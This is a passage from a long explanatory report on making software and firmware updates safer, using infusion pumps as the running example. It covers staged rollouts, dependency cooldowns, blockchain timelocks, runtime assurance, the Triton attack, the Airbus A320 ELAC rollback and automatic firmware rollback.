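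Hospitals should also be able to refuse a place in the first group. If they accept, the maker should tell them which pumps have the new version and what to report. This is fairer, and it also improves detection because a nurse who knows that a pump has new firmware is more likely to report an odd restart. CrowdStrike's early adopters were companies that could decide for their own computers, but a patient can seldom choose a pump, so the hospital has to decide on the patient's behalf.

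### Who goes last

If an update closes a security hole, a staged rollout leaves the last group of pumps open to attack while the maker watches the others. The release can increase the danger, because an attacker who obtains the new firmware can compare it with the old and work out what the maker fixed. CrowdStrike similarly defends fast delivery on the grounds that attackers are getting faster and protection has to keep pace.

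This argument supports short stages much better than it supports having none. The CrowdStrike fault would have shown up on a handful of machines, probably within minutes, so delaying the update by an hour for all but a small first group would have prevented almost all the damage. Only rare faults take thousands of devices and weeks of observation to detect. For an urgent fix, the pump maker could watch the first hundred pumps for a day. That would give it a more than 99% chance of catching a fault that strikes one pump in 20, though a greater chance of missing a rarer fault than in a longer rollout.

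The maker can also order the later groups by how exposed they are to the security hole. If an attacker can exploit it only over a network, connected pumps should come right after the first hundred, and pumps that staff keep offline can go last.

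## When does a delay before activation help, and when does it harm?

An activation delay holds an update back for a set time, which gives people a chance to find a fault before anyone runs it, whereas in a staged rollout somebody always has to run the update first. The delay helps only if somebody examines the update during that time and can still cancel it. The delay also keeps the old version in service, along with any fault the update was meant to correct.

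Activation delays take three forms, which differ in who waits and who does the looking:

- A cooldown applies to dependencies. The pump maker's build system might refuse any version of the wireless module that is less than three days old, in the hope that other users or security companies will find a malicious one first.
- An operator's hold applies to a finished update. A hospital might keep new firmware on its pump server for a week and inspect it before any pump installs it.
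- A timelock applies to a change that somebody has already approved. The change waits in public so that the people it affects can object or leave. Timelocks are common in blockchain finance, where programs on a shared public ledger hold people's money.

### Three days for new dependencies

In July 2026 GitHub changed its update bot, Dependabot, to ignore any release less than three days old. Security updates are exempt, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, and each project can choose a different wait or none.

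The argument for a three-day delay is that attacks on popular packages are usually short. In September 2025 an attacker tricked a maintainer into revealing login details and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together have more than two billion downloads a week. npm removed them after about two hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported supply-chain attacks between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that a cooldown could have kept out most of the short-lived malicious releases. The examples it names each lasted only hours, so they would support a one-day delay almost as well as a three-day one.

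In November 2025, the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks. A seven-day cooldown would have blocked the eight that lasted less than a week, and a 14-day cooldown would have blocked all but one of the ten. Willison's *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* quotes Woodruff's view that cooldowns are "empirically effective" even though some attackers will get past them. Both sets include the attack on Solana web3.js, a toolkit for cryptocurrency programs, so together they contain fewer than 31 separate attacks.

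Few projects used Dependabot's cooldown setting while it was optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,462 popular projects that had Dependabot. Between July 2025, when the setting appeared, and the end of April 2026, 135 of them switched it on, and none had dropped it entirely by then. The most common wait was seven days, used in 64% of the configurations with a general delay.

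The popularity of seven-day cooldowns is weak evidence that seven days is the right length. Automatic checking tools prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions that were purely for security, and one such tool, zizmor, flags any cooldown shorter than seven days by default. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not show that either three or seven days is best.

### Packages that nobody watches

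All these detection times come from packages that thousands of people use and many automatic scanners examine. Malicious code in obscure packages can go undetected for years. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, mentions one that stole access keys for Amazon's cloud service. It had 37,100 downloads and was on PyPI, the main public registry for Python, from March 2021 to November 2024, so even a three-year cooldown would have let it through.

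A pump's wireless module may have only a few dozen customers, and perhaps nobody outside the supplier ever examines a new release. Delaying activation of such a release helps only if the pump maker examines it during the delay.

The user also has to hear about the discovery. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), which describes a new scanner for Python packages, reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on the main PyPI mirrors, which are copies run by other organisations. A maker that downloads from a mirror could wait three days and still install a package that PyPI had already removed.

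A delay can also fail because it is counted from the wrong date. The OVHcloud attacker replaced the files of existing versions, so the replacements would have passed a check on the version's age. For components of GitHub's automated jobs, Dependabot counts from the date of the source revision instead of the release date. A version written 100 days ago and published yesterday therefore passes a seven-day cooldown.

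### A model of the best delay

A simple model shows how the speed of detection and the cost of waiting combine. Its numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Let L be the expected loss from installing a release at once, allowing for the chance that it is bad. Suppose that the chance that a bad release is still undetected after d days falls as e^(−d/T), where T is the average time to detection, and that each day of delay costs c. The expected cost of waiting d days is then

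L e^(−d/T) + c d

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as it cuts the expected loss by more than it adds in delay. The two effects balance when (L/T) e^(−d/T) = c, so the best delay is

d = T ln(L/(Tc)), or zero if that is negative

With T = 0.5 day, L = 100 and c = 1, the best delay is 0.5 × ln 200, or about 2.6 days, which reduces the expected harm from 100 to about 3. If the update closes a hole that attackers are already using, c might be 200, and the best delay would then be 0.5 × ln 1, or zero.

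| Average time to detection (T) | Cost of each day's delay (c) | Best delay | Expected cost (100 with no delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 day | 1 | 2.6 days | 3 |
| 0.5 day | 20 | 1.2 days | 33 |
| 0.5 day | 200 | None | 100 |
| 5 days | 1 | 15 days | 20 |
| 50 days | 1 | 35 days | 85 |
| 100 days | 1 | None | 100 |

As detection gets slower, the best delay at first gets longer, but it brings less and less benefit. By the time T reaches 100 days, each day of delay does more harm than it prevents, and the best choice in the model is to install at once and rely on other defences.

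The formula also assumes that somebody eventually finds every bad release. If 20% of bad releases contain dormant code that nobody finds during any practical wait, the best delay for the table's top row falls only from 2.6 to 2.5 days, but the expected cost rises from 3 to 23, and a longer wait would not reduce it. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. The XZ Utils backdoor went unnoticed for five weeks, longer than almost any cooldown in use.

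Most malware in public registries acts sooner. In the sample from *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94% of the malicious packages attacked during installation. But attackers have had little reason to wait so far, because many victims install new releases within hours. If cooldowns become normal, attackers can easily add a two-week timer to their malware.

### How fast do attackers use a published hole?

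The model's least realistic assumption is that every day of delay does the same harm. For a security fix, the harm depends on when attackers begin to exploit the vulnerability, and the published figures on that timing seem to contradict one another.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counts 495 vulnerabilities that the security company VulnCheck newly recorded as under attack in the first half of 2026. For 23% of them, attacks had begun by the day the vulnerability was published, down from 29% in 2025. But the median time from publication to the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, draws on investigations by Google's security company Mandiant and reports that attacks in 2025 began on average about seven days before a fix was available.

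A third source, the Zero Day Clock project, had a mean of minus eight hours on 23 July 2026, compared with 21.5 days for 2025 (Geenens, 2026, *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge*). The long-term trend in that series is doubtful because, according to jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), almost nobody kept systematic records of exploited holes in 2018, when the series starts, and the project leaves important terms undefined.

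VulnCheck's median and Mandiant's mean can both be right. VulnCheck's list includes old vulnerabilities that attackers first used months or years later, which raises the median, while a few that attackers used long before anyone else knew of them can pull a mean below zero. Both figures also exclude vulnerabilities that nobody attacks, which are nearly all of them. VulnCheck's 495 equal 1.4% of the number published in the same six months. That implies a total of about 35,000, of which roughly 200, or about 0.6%, came under attack within 31 days of publication.

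The sources also differ on the trend. Rapid7 (2026) reports that the number of newly published serious vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks rose from 71 to 146 in 2025, while VulnCheck's count of early attacks has stayed at about 200 since 2024.

A three-day wait does very little harm for most fixes, but for a few it could be disastrous. If a maker sets one wait for all fixes, it will be the wrong length for both kinds. Garrity cites a directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that recommends fixing a security hole in as little as three days when, for example, attackers are already using it. A three-day cooldown would use up all of that time.

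These figures come mostly from ordinary software, and a third of the exploited holes in VulnCheck's data were in systems that run websites. Most infusion pumps will be harder for attackers to reach. But delaying a pump update that corrects a wrong dose limit is dangerous even without an attacker, because the fault can injure a patient on any day.

### Letting urgent fixes through

A cooldown that delays security fixes as well as ordinary releases can easily do more harm than good. The blog post *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* gives an example that assumes 25 published security holes a year in a project's dependencies and one malicious release every ten years. Under these assumptions, an eight-day cooldown adds 175 days a year of exposure to known holes, counting each hole separately, and prevents one break-in every 69 years. The cooldown is worthwhile only if one break-in does at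 least as much damage as about 12,000 days of exposure to a known hole.

The post's inputs are guesses, and according to the post, the true break-even point could be 6,000 or 30,000. The conclusion reverses at much higher stakes. If a break-in is as bad as a million days of exposure, the post's figure for critical infrastructure, the best cooldown is 90 days. Most of the calculated harm from a cooldown also disappears if security fixes skip it, as they do in Dependabot.

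The exemption can only help with fixes that are labelled as security fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 832 vulnerabilities in Java libraries and found that developers fixed 43% of them without any public sign that the change concerned security. Where the dates were known, the fixed version came out before the official announcement about 82% of the time. Until that announcement, an update tool cannot distinguish an unlabelled fix from a routine release, so it delays both.

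Three extra days may not matter much in practice. Hasan and colleagues found that projects without Dependabot took a median of 110.6 days to adopt a corrected version, compared with 10.4 days for those with its routine updates switched on. The projects with Dependabot may have been better run, which could explain the difference. Even so, slow adoption is probably a more pressing concern than a three-day delay.

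An attacker who controls a package could publish a malicious version, announce that it fixes a serious hole in the previous one, and get an official vulnerability number for that hole. Projects that exempt security fixes from the delay would then receive the malicious version before anyone else. To prevent this, a device maker could require someone other than the publisher to confirm the hole. As in a staged rollout, it could also shorten the examination of an urgent fix instead of skipping it.

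### If everyone waits, who finds the problem?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that a cooldown works by letting other people get hacked first. If everybody adopted one, there would be no early victims, and detection might take longer on average.

The usual reply is that scanners and researchers examine new releases without installing them on anything important. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* supports this with a scanner that took about 34 seconds per package and found 219 malicious packages missing from two public databases. But customers noticed the attacks on OVHcloud and AOMEI, and Freund found the XZ backdoor while running the compromised library. If everyone waited, discoveries like these would come later, though nobody can yet measure how much later.

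The post proposes an upload queue instead. The registry would hold every new release for a few days before anyone could install it, while scanners and volunteers examined it. The maintainers would get notice of each coming release, so they would learn at once of any they had not made. Debian has worked this way for decades, and a new package normally waits two to ten days before it enters the "testing" collection. A pump maker could do much the same by giving each signed release to an independent laboratory a week before hospitals get it.

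Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that age is a poor guide to trust, since a 30-day-old package can still be malicious. Sonatype has an interest in this argument because it sells a tool that judges releases by their behaviour, but the point is sound. It applies to passive waiting, though, not to a delay during which someone inspects the release.

### Timelocks in blockchain finance

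Blockchain projects provide unusually good evidence about enforced delays because the ledger records each change and when it took effect. Typically, a project's token holders vote on a change, and the project's program then does not apply it until a delay, called a timelock, has passed.

A delay can let users who distrust an approved change withdraw their money before it takes effect. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) gives the example of dYdX, an exchange where changes wait at least 48 hours. Users are safe from a malicious change only if they can complete a withdrawal before the wait ends. The paper adds that this kind of delay, called a timelock, is not enough without a secure upgrade process that the operator has to follow.

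Removing the delay can leave no time to stop an attack. On 27 March 2026 Drift, a trading platform, moved its administrative powers to a council that needed only two of five signatures to make changes, which took effect immediately, according to QuillAudits, a company that sells monitoring. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026) reports that on 1 April an attacker took over the council's powers and stole about $280 million. A one-day delay would have left time to cancel the takeover if somebody was watching. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes a similar attack on another project, UPCX, which also had no delay on upgrades.

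The attack on Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, in April 2022 shows how an emergency route can defeat a delay. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* explains that the attacker submitted a malicious proposal, waited the required 24 hours, and then used the emergency procedure. The attacker borrowed enough money to win the vote. Sigma Prime points out that emergency votes took effect as soon as they passed, so the attacker could vote, take the money and repay the loan in one step. The attack cost about $182 million in total, and Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) put the theft of users' assets at about $77 million. The 24-hour wait came before the vote, when the proposal may have looked hopeless. A wait after the vote would have shown everyone that the change was about to happen and made the loan impossible to repay in time.

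Even a public delay before activation doesn't protect users if nobody understands the change. In May 2023, voters in Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, approved a proposal that appeared to penalise cheats. White reports that the attacker had slipped in an extra function and used it to create 1.2 million votes and take control of the project.

Moonwell, a lending platform, did better against a cruder attack in March 2026. An attacker spent about $1,800 on votes and proposed a change that put about $1 million at risk, according to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack*. The voting period gave other holders time to respond, and 68% of the votes were against the change when Web3 Is Going Just Great published *Moonwell faces $1 million governance attack*, before voting closed. A small group of guardians could also cancel the change.

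Timelocks do the most harm when a bad change is already in force and the fix has to wait. On 29 September 2021 Compound, another lending platform, activated a change with a bug that paid some users far too many of its COMP tokens. The change had passed by 729,781 votes to 0, so the review had not revealed the bug. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* quotes the founder, Robert Leshner, as saying that nobody could switch the payments off and that any change took seven days. Blockworks notes that the process was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through.

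The fix took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty change. Leshner had put the worst case at 280,000 tokens. According to Compound (2021), by mid-October users had returned 163,000 tokens, and about 200,000 more were still missing.

In February 2026 Moonwell's system had a similar problem with a wrong price. Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that Moonwell's risk managers cut the borrowing limit to almost nothing within four minutes. But correcting the price took a five-day vote and timelock, and borrowers kept losing their collateral in the meantime.

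Compound and Moonwell could have limited these losses by separating the power to stop something from the power to change it. Adding new code should take days, because an attacker could use new code to do anything. Switching off a payment can be immediate, because the worst an attacker can do with that power is interrupt the service. *Legitimate Overrides*, a dataset of emergency actions in blockchain projects, lists 137 interventions and estimates that they prevented $2.51 billion in losses.

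This does not transfer directly to medical devices, where an interruption can itself kill. A hospital could safely let many people cancel a pending update, but not stop its pumps. Patients also cannot disconnect from a pump the way investors can withdraw their money. The hospital would have to object for them, and it usually has no source code to read during the delay.

### Ruter's plan for its buses

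Ruter, which organises public transport in and around Oslo, is already trying out a delay on updates to its buses. In 2025 it tested two electric buses inside a mountain to cut them off from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong. The other, a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL, cannot receive updates over the air.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong can access the battery and power control system of its bus through the mobile network, for updates and diagnostics. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter does not allege that Yutong has done so.

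Yutong calls remote control of its buses "technically impossible". In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says the bus's communications unit has no physical connection to its steering, propulsion or brakes. It also says that updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

Ruter's claim is about the battery and power supply, which Yutong's denial does not mention, even though a bus cannot drive without power. An independent engineer could settle the matter by tracing the connection from the communications unit to the battery controller. The concern is not limited to Yutong, since other new buses, such as the Mercedes eIntouro, also accept updates over the air, according to Sustainable Bus.

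Ruter chose to delay signals to the bus so that its staff can inspect updates before they arrive. This is fairly easy because the Yutong bus has only one connection to the outside. When Ruter published the results, it was already introducing the delay, along with firewalls and stricter requirements for new buses.

The detection times for npm packages don't apply here, because Ruter's own staff may be the only people who examine the update. Without Yutong's source code, they would probably see little of what the code does, and they would see nothing if the file is encrypted and Ruter has no key. They could still check which of the bus's computers each update is for. Yutong says no update should go to the battery controller, so Ruter would have reason to refuse one that did. After that, Ruter could run the update on a single bus away from traffic, though code set to activate months later would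 pass that test.

A delay is much less useful against direct commands. If someone orders the bus to shut down, holding the order for an hour won't reduce the damage unless Ruter's staff recognise and block it in that time. A firewall that lets through only a short list of expected messages would protect the bus better.

The length of the hold should depend on the update. Suppose, again as an illustration, that Ruter's staff take an average of ten days to find a malicious update, and that L = 100. For a new display menu with c = 1, the model gives a hold of 10 × ln 10, or about 23 days. For an update that prevents battery fires, with c = 20, the result is negative, so Ruter should not hold the update while the buses are carrying passengers. It could instead park the affected buses while it inspects the update, which would reduce service but put nobody at risk.

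## What limits the harm once a bad update is running?

Malicious code that stays dormant for months can outlast a trial, a staged rollout and any practical delay, so some bad updates will eventually run. Engineers can limit the harm by restricting what an updated program can do and by preparing a way to restore the previous version, but both precautions fail if the update can alter them.

### A simple controller that can take over

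Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex design in the 1990s to let engineers replace control software while a machine was running. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but changes often, with a simple one that engineers have verified and rarely change. A monitor selects which of the two controls the machine. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance.

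Take a tank in a chemical plant that overflows when the liquid reaches 400 cm. The complex controller adjusts the inlet valve to keep production steady and save energy. The simple controller can only close the valve. The design works like this:

1. Engineers define the safe region, here any level below 400 cm.
2. They calculate how far the level could still rise before the simple controller had fully closed the valve.
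3. They set a threshold that leaves room for that rise.
4. Once a second, the monitor reads the level from its own sensor. Below the threshold, it passes the complex controller's commands to the valve.
5. At or above the threshold, it disconnects the complex controller and the simple one closes the valve. The simple controller stays in charge until the level has fallen well below the threshold, say to 350 cm.

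Let H be the overflow level, e the sensor's largest error, r the fastest possible rise, c the time between checks and v the time the valve takes to close. A valve that closes steadily lets through half its full flow on average while closing. The threshold is then

H − e − r(c + v/2)

With an error of 2 cm, a rise of 2 cm a second, a check every second and a valve that closes in ten seconds, the threshold is 400 − 2 − 2 × (1 + 5) = 386 cm. The calculation assumes the complex controller opens the valve fully at the worst moment, so it holds whether an update is faulty or malicious.

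This guarantee can fail if the monitor runs too infrequently. If the processor is so busy that the monitor runs only every ten seconds, the threshold should drop from 386 cm to 368 cm. If it stays at 386 cm, the monitor could read just under that when the true level is almost 388 cm. By the next check, the level would be about 408 cm and the tank would have overflowed.

In 2019, Ankush Desai and colleagues tested SOTER, a runtime assurance system for robots, in 104 hours of simulated drone flight. The safe controllers took control 109 times to avert a possible failure, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In each crash, SOTER's monitor had made the correct decision, but the computer ran the safe controller too late.

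The best-known success in aviation is the automatic ground collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. It continually calculates the path of an automatic pull-up and takes over from the pilot at the last moment when that path would still clear the ground. It has saved at least ten pilots, some of whom had blacked out. The switching rule is of the same kind, though the system guards against pilots' mistakes rather than bad updates. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives an example closer to Simplex in the Boeing 777, whose flight computers can fall back on simpler control rules based on those of the older 747.

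An infusion pump could have a separate chip that counts the motor's turns and cuts the power once the pump has delivered 10,000 micrograms. The order that the 16-bit error let through set a rate of 700 micrograms a minute, so the chip would stop that infusion after about 14 minutes. But it could not protect a patient who was getting too little of a drug. Stopping is usually safe with a painkiller but can be fatal with a drug that keeps up blood pressure, so for some drugs the pump has no simple action that is always safe. Simplex also does not prevent harm inside the safe region, so a malicious update could ruin every batch in the tank without overfilling it.

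### Triton: an attack on the safety controllers

Many industrial plants already have something like the simple controller, called a safety instrumented system. It is a set of separate controllers that detect dangerous conditions and shut the process down. An attacker who wants to cause an explosion has to disable these controllers or wait for them to fail. In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers, Triconex models from Schneider Electric, at a Saudi petrochemical plant that E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh. They entered the plant's office computers through a badly configured firewall and from there reached the safety controllers' network.

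The malware, known as Triton or HatMan, had two parts, according to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017). One ran on a PC and communicated with the controller. The other went into the controller and changed the firmware in its working memory. The attackers could then send specially made network messages to read or alter that memory and run any code they liked.

A Triconex controller has a physical key switch that engineers are supposed to turn to "program" only while changing the controller's software. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the security company Dragos found the key had been in "program" during the attack. The plant had also connected its safety system to the operations network, against recommended practice.

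Turning the key back after the malicious code was installed would not have helped. Chemical Facility Security News (2018) quotes an official analysis that found the code worked in every key position, including "run". Software in the controller therefore seems to have enforced the key's position, and altered software could bypass it. A switch that cuts the write signal to a memory chip gives stronger protection because no program can override it. If the switch protected the permanent memory, malware could still change the working copy of the software, but a restart would restore the original.

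The attackers used Triton in June and August 2017, according to the FBI. In August, some controllers compared the application code in their redundant processors, found a mismatch, and shut the plant down. Packet Storm's *Hackers use Triton malware to shut down plant, industrial systems* reports that FireEye's researchers believe the attackers wanted to be able to cause physical damage and triggered the shutdown by accident. If the attackers had correctly made the same change to every processor, the comparison would probably have passed, and the plant would have kept running with safety controllers that an intruder could switch off.

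The shutdown led to the investigation that uncovered the malware, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). Investigators could not rule out an insider at first. E&E News reports that they also feared the intruders had left time bombs elsewhere in the plant. The US government later blamed TsNIIKhM, a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

Schneider's advice, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security passed on, is to isolate the safety network, lock the controllers in cabinets and never leave them in program mode. People forget to turn the key back, so a plant should also have an alarm that sounds whenever a key is still in "program" after the work is done.

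### Barriers inside a device

A separate computer is the strongest barrier between two programs, but many devices run several programs on one processor. A small kernel such as seL4 can then keep them apart. It gives each program its own area of memory and blocks access to the other programs' memory. It also gives each a fixed share of processor time, so a program stuck in a loop cannot use up the others' time, and controls which equipment each program may use.

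In the pump, only the dose program would have access to the motor. A malicious update to the wireless module could then cut the pump off from the network or send it a false drug library, but it could not run the motor. An update to the kernel could remove every barrier, so it needs the strictest checks.

Programs still have to exchange messages, and harm can spread through them. In the Jeep recall, incomplete messages from an updated communications unit could reset the processor that controlled the hybrid drive. The receiving program should check the length and range of every message and continue to operate safely when one is missing or invalid.

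### Redundant channels with different software

Aircraft and power plants often have two or more channels that can each do the same job. This protects against a broken part, but if every channel runs the same program, one bug can disable them all. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, had two identical navigation computers running identical software. The backup computer failed when a number was too large to fit into 16 bits. The main one failed for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later, and the rocket broke up.

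Diverse redundancy gives each channel a program from a different team, ideally on a different type of processor. Suppose three such channels vote, and each gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 requests. If their errors were independent, two or more would be wrong together only about three times in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 with 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. In a million tests, two or more of the programs failed together 1,255 times, far more often than independence would predict, because the students had made mistakes in the same difficult places.

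Using different programs therefore gives less protection than the multiplication suggests, and none against a mistake in the shared specification. It does make sabotage harder, because an attacker has to compromise both suppliers, or a compiler or dependency that both use.

A cheaper method is to update the channels at different times. In a device with three voting channels, the maker could put the new version on one and keep the old version on the other two for a month. If the new version goes wrong, the two old ones outvote it, and the disagreement alerts the maker.

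This method has several drawbacks. Versions can disagree by design, as when firmware 5.3 rejects a dose that 5.2 accepts, so the maker has to program the voting program to allow for these differences. The maker also has to test the versions running together as well as each one alone. Like a staged rollout, the method fails against malicious code set to activate later, and it delays security fixes for the remaining channels.

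### The Airbus A320 recall

In the Airbus A320, two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) move the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down and roll the aircraft. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose pitched down without a command. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of records from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which is leading the investigation.

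According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened while control was switching between the ELACs. JetBlue named the second ELAC as the cause in its fault report, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reproduces.

Airbus tested possible explanations on a simulator with real aircraft parts. The only one it did not rule out was that a high-energy particle had changed a bit in the computer's memory or processor. Airbus linked the weakness to software version L104 on one type of ELAC. L104 was itself meant to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

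On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) told airlines to return to the earlier version, L103+, before the next flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made this compulsory the same day. They warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base.

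The order affected about 6,000 of the 11,300 A320-family jets in service, and some 3,000 A320-family jets were in the air when Airbus issued it, according to CTV News' *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident*. Airbus allowed three hours of labour for each aircraft. On most, technicians loaded L103+ into one computer, checked the version number, then did the same with the other. Some aircraft could not load software this way and needed two replacement computers. Industry sources told Reuters that more than 1,000 aircraft might need new hardware.

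The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register. About 550 of them needed work, at an estimated labour cost of $255 each. Fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide still needed work by 1 December, according to Airbus (2025). FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that JetBlue was affected more than most US airlines, with 50 of its 150 affected aircraft still grounded on 30 November.

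The rollback was quick because L103+ was already an approved version that mechanics could install with ordinary maintenance procedures. A maker that had deleted its old versions, or let their approval lapse, would have had to write and test a new version while the fleet waited.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July and in force from 22 July, replaced the emergency order. It keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install suitable later versions as well as L103+. It also gives them seven days to update the affected aircraft's flight manuals.

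The cause is still unproven. The NTSB has not finished its investigation and lists the ELAC's software design only as a possible contributing factor. Airbus blamed intense solar radiation, but *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, finds that no solar particle storm was in progress that day and gives a cosmic ray as the more likely cause. On 11 November, with L104 still in service, such a storm raised radiation at cruising altitudes to nearly ten times its normal level, the highest in almost 20 years. EASA's directive mentions only the October incident. If radiation easily upset L104, more incidents might have been expected during the storm, although the strongest radiation was on high-latitude routes.

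Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that software can make an aircraft more sensitive to radiation because the program determines what happens after a bit flips in the hardware. One flipped bit can turn the number 5 into 16,389. The Airbus A380 landing-gear software that Daniels helped write kept three copies of each critical value so that it could detect and restore a corrupted one. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without enough protection of this kind and without a cross-check by another channel, but calls this a guess.

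Ladkin (2025) suggests in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* that L104 may act on some condition that L103+ ignored, or that the hardware may differ. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that the function in question depends on software that Thales is not responsible for.

### Automatic return to the old version

A hospital cannot send a mechanic to every pump within a weekend, so the pump should be able to go back by itself. With two memory slots, it can do so as follows:

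1. The pump writes the new firmware into the idle slot and marks it "on trial".
2. It restarts from that slot, and the start-up program adds one to a count of attempts.
3. If the new firmware passes its health checks, the pump marks it "good" and clears the count.
4. If the firmware crashes or freezes, the pump restarts and tries again. After three failed attempts, the start-up program returns to the old slot.

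A frozen program cannot restart itself, so the pump needs a watchdog timer, a small circuit that restarts the processor unless the program resets the timer at regular intervals, perhaps every second. It catches a frozen program but not one that keeps resetting the timer while delivering the wrong dose. Malicious firmware can do this and also mark itself "good".

If both slots hold bad firmware, the pump needs a recovery image, a small program in memory that no update can write to. Nobody can correct mistakes in this program later, so it should only fetch, check and install a signed version of the firmware.

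Returning to old firmware can also fail if the update changed the format of stored data. Version 5.2 may be unable to read a drug library that 5.3 converted, and may halt. The pump should therefore keep the old library with the old firmware. It should also restart only when no infusion is running, unless a separate motor controller can continue the infusion.

### When the old version has a security hole

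Rollback conflicts with the protection against downgrade attacks. Suppose 5.2 has a hole through which an intruder can change doses over the wireless network, and 5.3 closes it but sometimes freezes. A counter that blocks 5.2 traps the pump on a faulty version. Without the counter, an attacker could push the pump back to 5.2 deliberately, for example by cutting its power three times during the trial. Makers have several ways to reconcile the two:

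| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Late counter | The counter rises only after 5.3 has run well for a set time, such as a week | An attacker can reinstall 5.2 during that week; a fault that appears later has no rollback |
| Separate security number | The maker raises the number only when a release closes a serious hole, and the pump accepts any version with the current number | The pump cannot return to 5.2, because 5.3 closed a hole |
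| Re-release | The maker signs the old code again as version 5.4, with a small fix for the hole | It takes time, and the pump must still be able to receive updates |
| Signed permission | The maker authorises one pump to install one old version for one day, and a technician confirms at the pump | Someone has to visit each pump; a thief with the signing key could issue permissions |

Android phones use a separate security number, so ordinary faults remain easy to undo. For the pump, a re-release is the best option because it stops the freezing without reopening the security hole. If patients cannot wait for it, the hospital could use a signed permission to return to version 5.2 and switch off the wireless connection. Switching off the connection would block the intruder's route, but staff would have to load drug libraries by hand.

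The A320 recall was closest to a signed permission. Airbus and the regulators named one old version, and mechanics installed it on each aircraft. Airlines gave up whatever extra protection the new version, L104, had provided, because a known danger in it outweighed that protection.

### When the repair cannot get through

Attackers can also cut devices off from remote repair, as in the eScan and Polish attacks, so the repair route should not depend on the running program.

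In 2019 Meng Xu, Manuel Huber and colleagues described a watchdog timer that restarts a device into its recovery program unless the device regularly receives a fresh signed message from the maker's server. Malware cannot forge this message without the maker's key. When the maker discovers an infection, it stops signing, the device restarts, and the recovery program installs the repair before anything else runs. A network failure would also restart the device, so a pump would have to postpone the restart until it was idle, and malware must not be able to tamper with the circuit that detects whether it is idle.

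The last resort is for people to take over from the software. In October 2026 the FAA examined a software fault in the Boeing 737 Max that can switch the autopilot to a simpler mode when a pilot abandons a landing, which adds to the crew's work. An FAA panel decided that the fault was not a safety concern because pilots keep full control and the warnings are clear, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing 737 Max Glitch Found Not to Be Safety Issue by FAA* (2026).

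People also need time to react. The JetBlue pilots could hardly have prevented injuries from a movement that lasted five seconds. A nurse who notices a faulty pump may have several minutes, but needs a working replacement. If every pump on the ward received the same update, the spare may have the same fault. A hospital could therefore keep a few spares on the previous version until the new one has proved reliable.

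## What changes when automated systems write the changes?

In the example of the pump's dose limit, one programmer wrote the change and another reviewed it. Software now does much of this work, in three ways:

- An update bot, such as Dependabot or its rival Renovate, proposes new versions of a project's dependencies. It follows fixed rules and writes no new code.
- An AI assistant suggests code to a programmer, who decides what to keep.
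- An AI agent receives a task in ordinary language, then reads the project's code, writes a change, tests it and submits it. A person may see only the result, or nothing at all.

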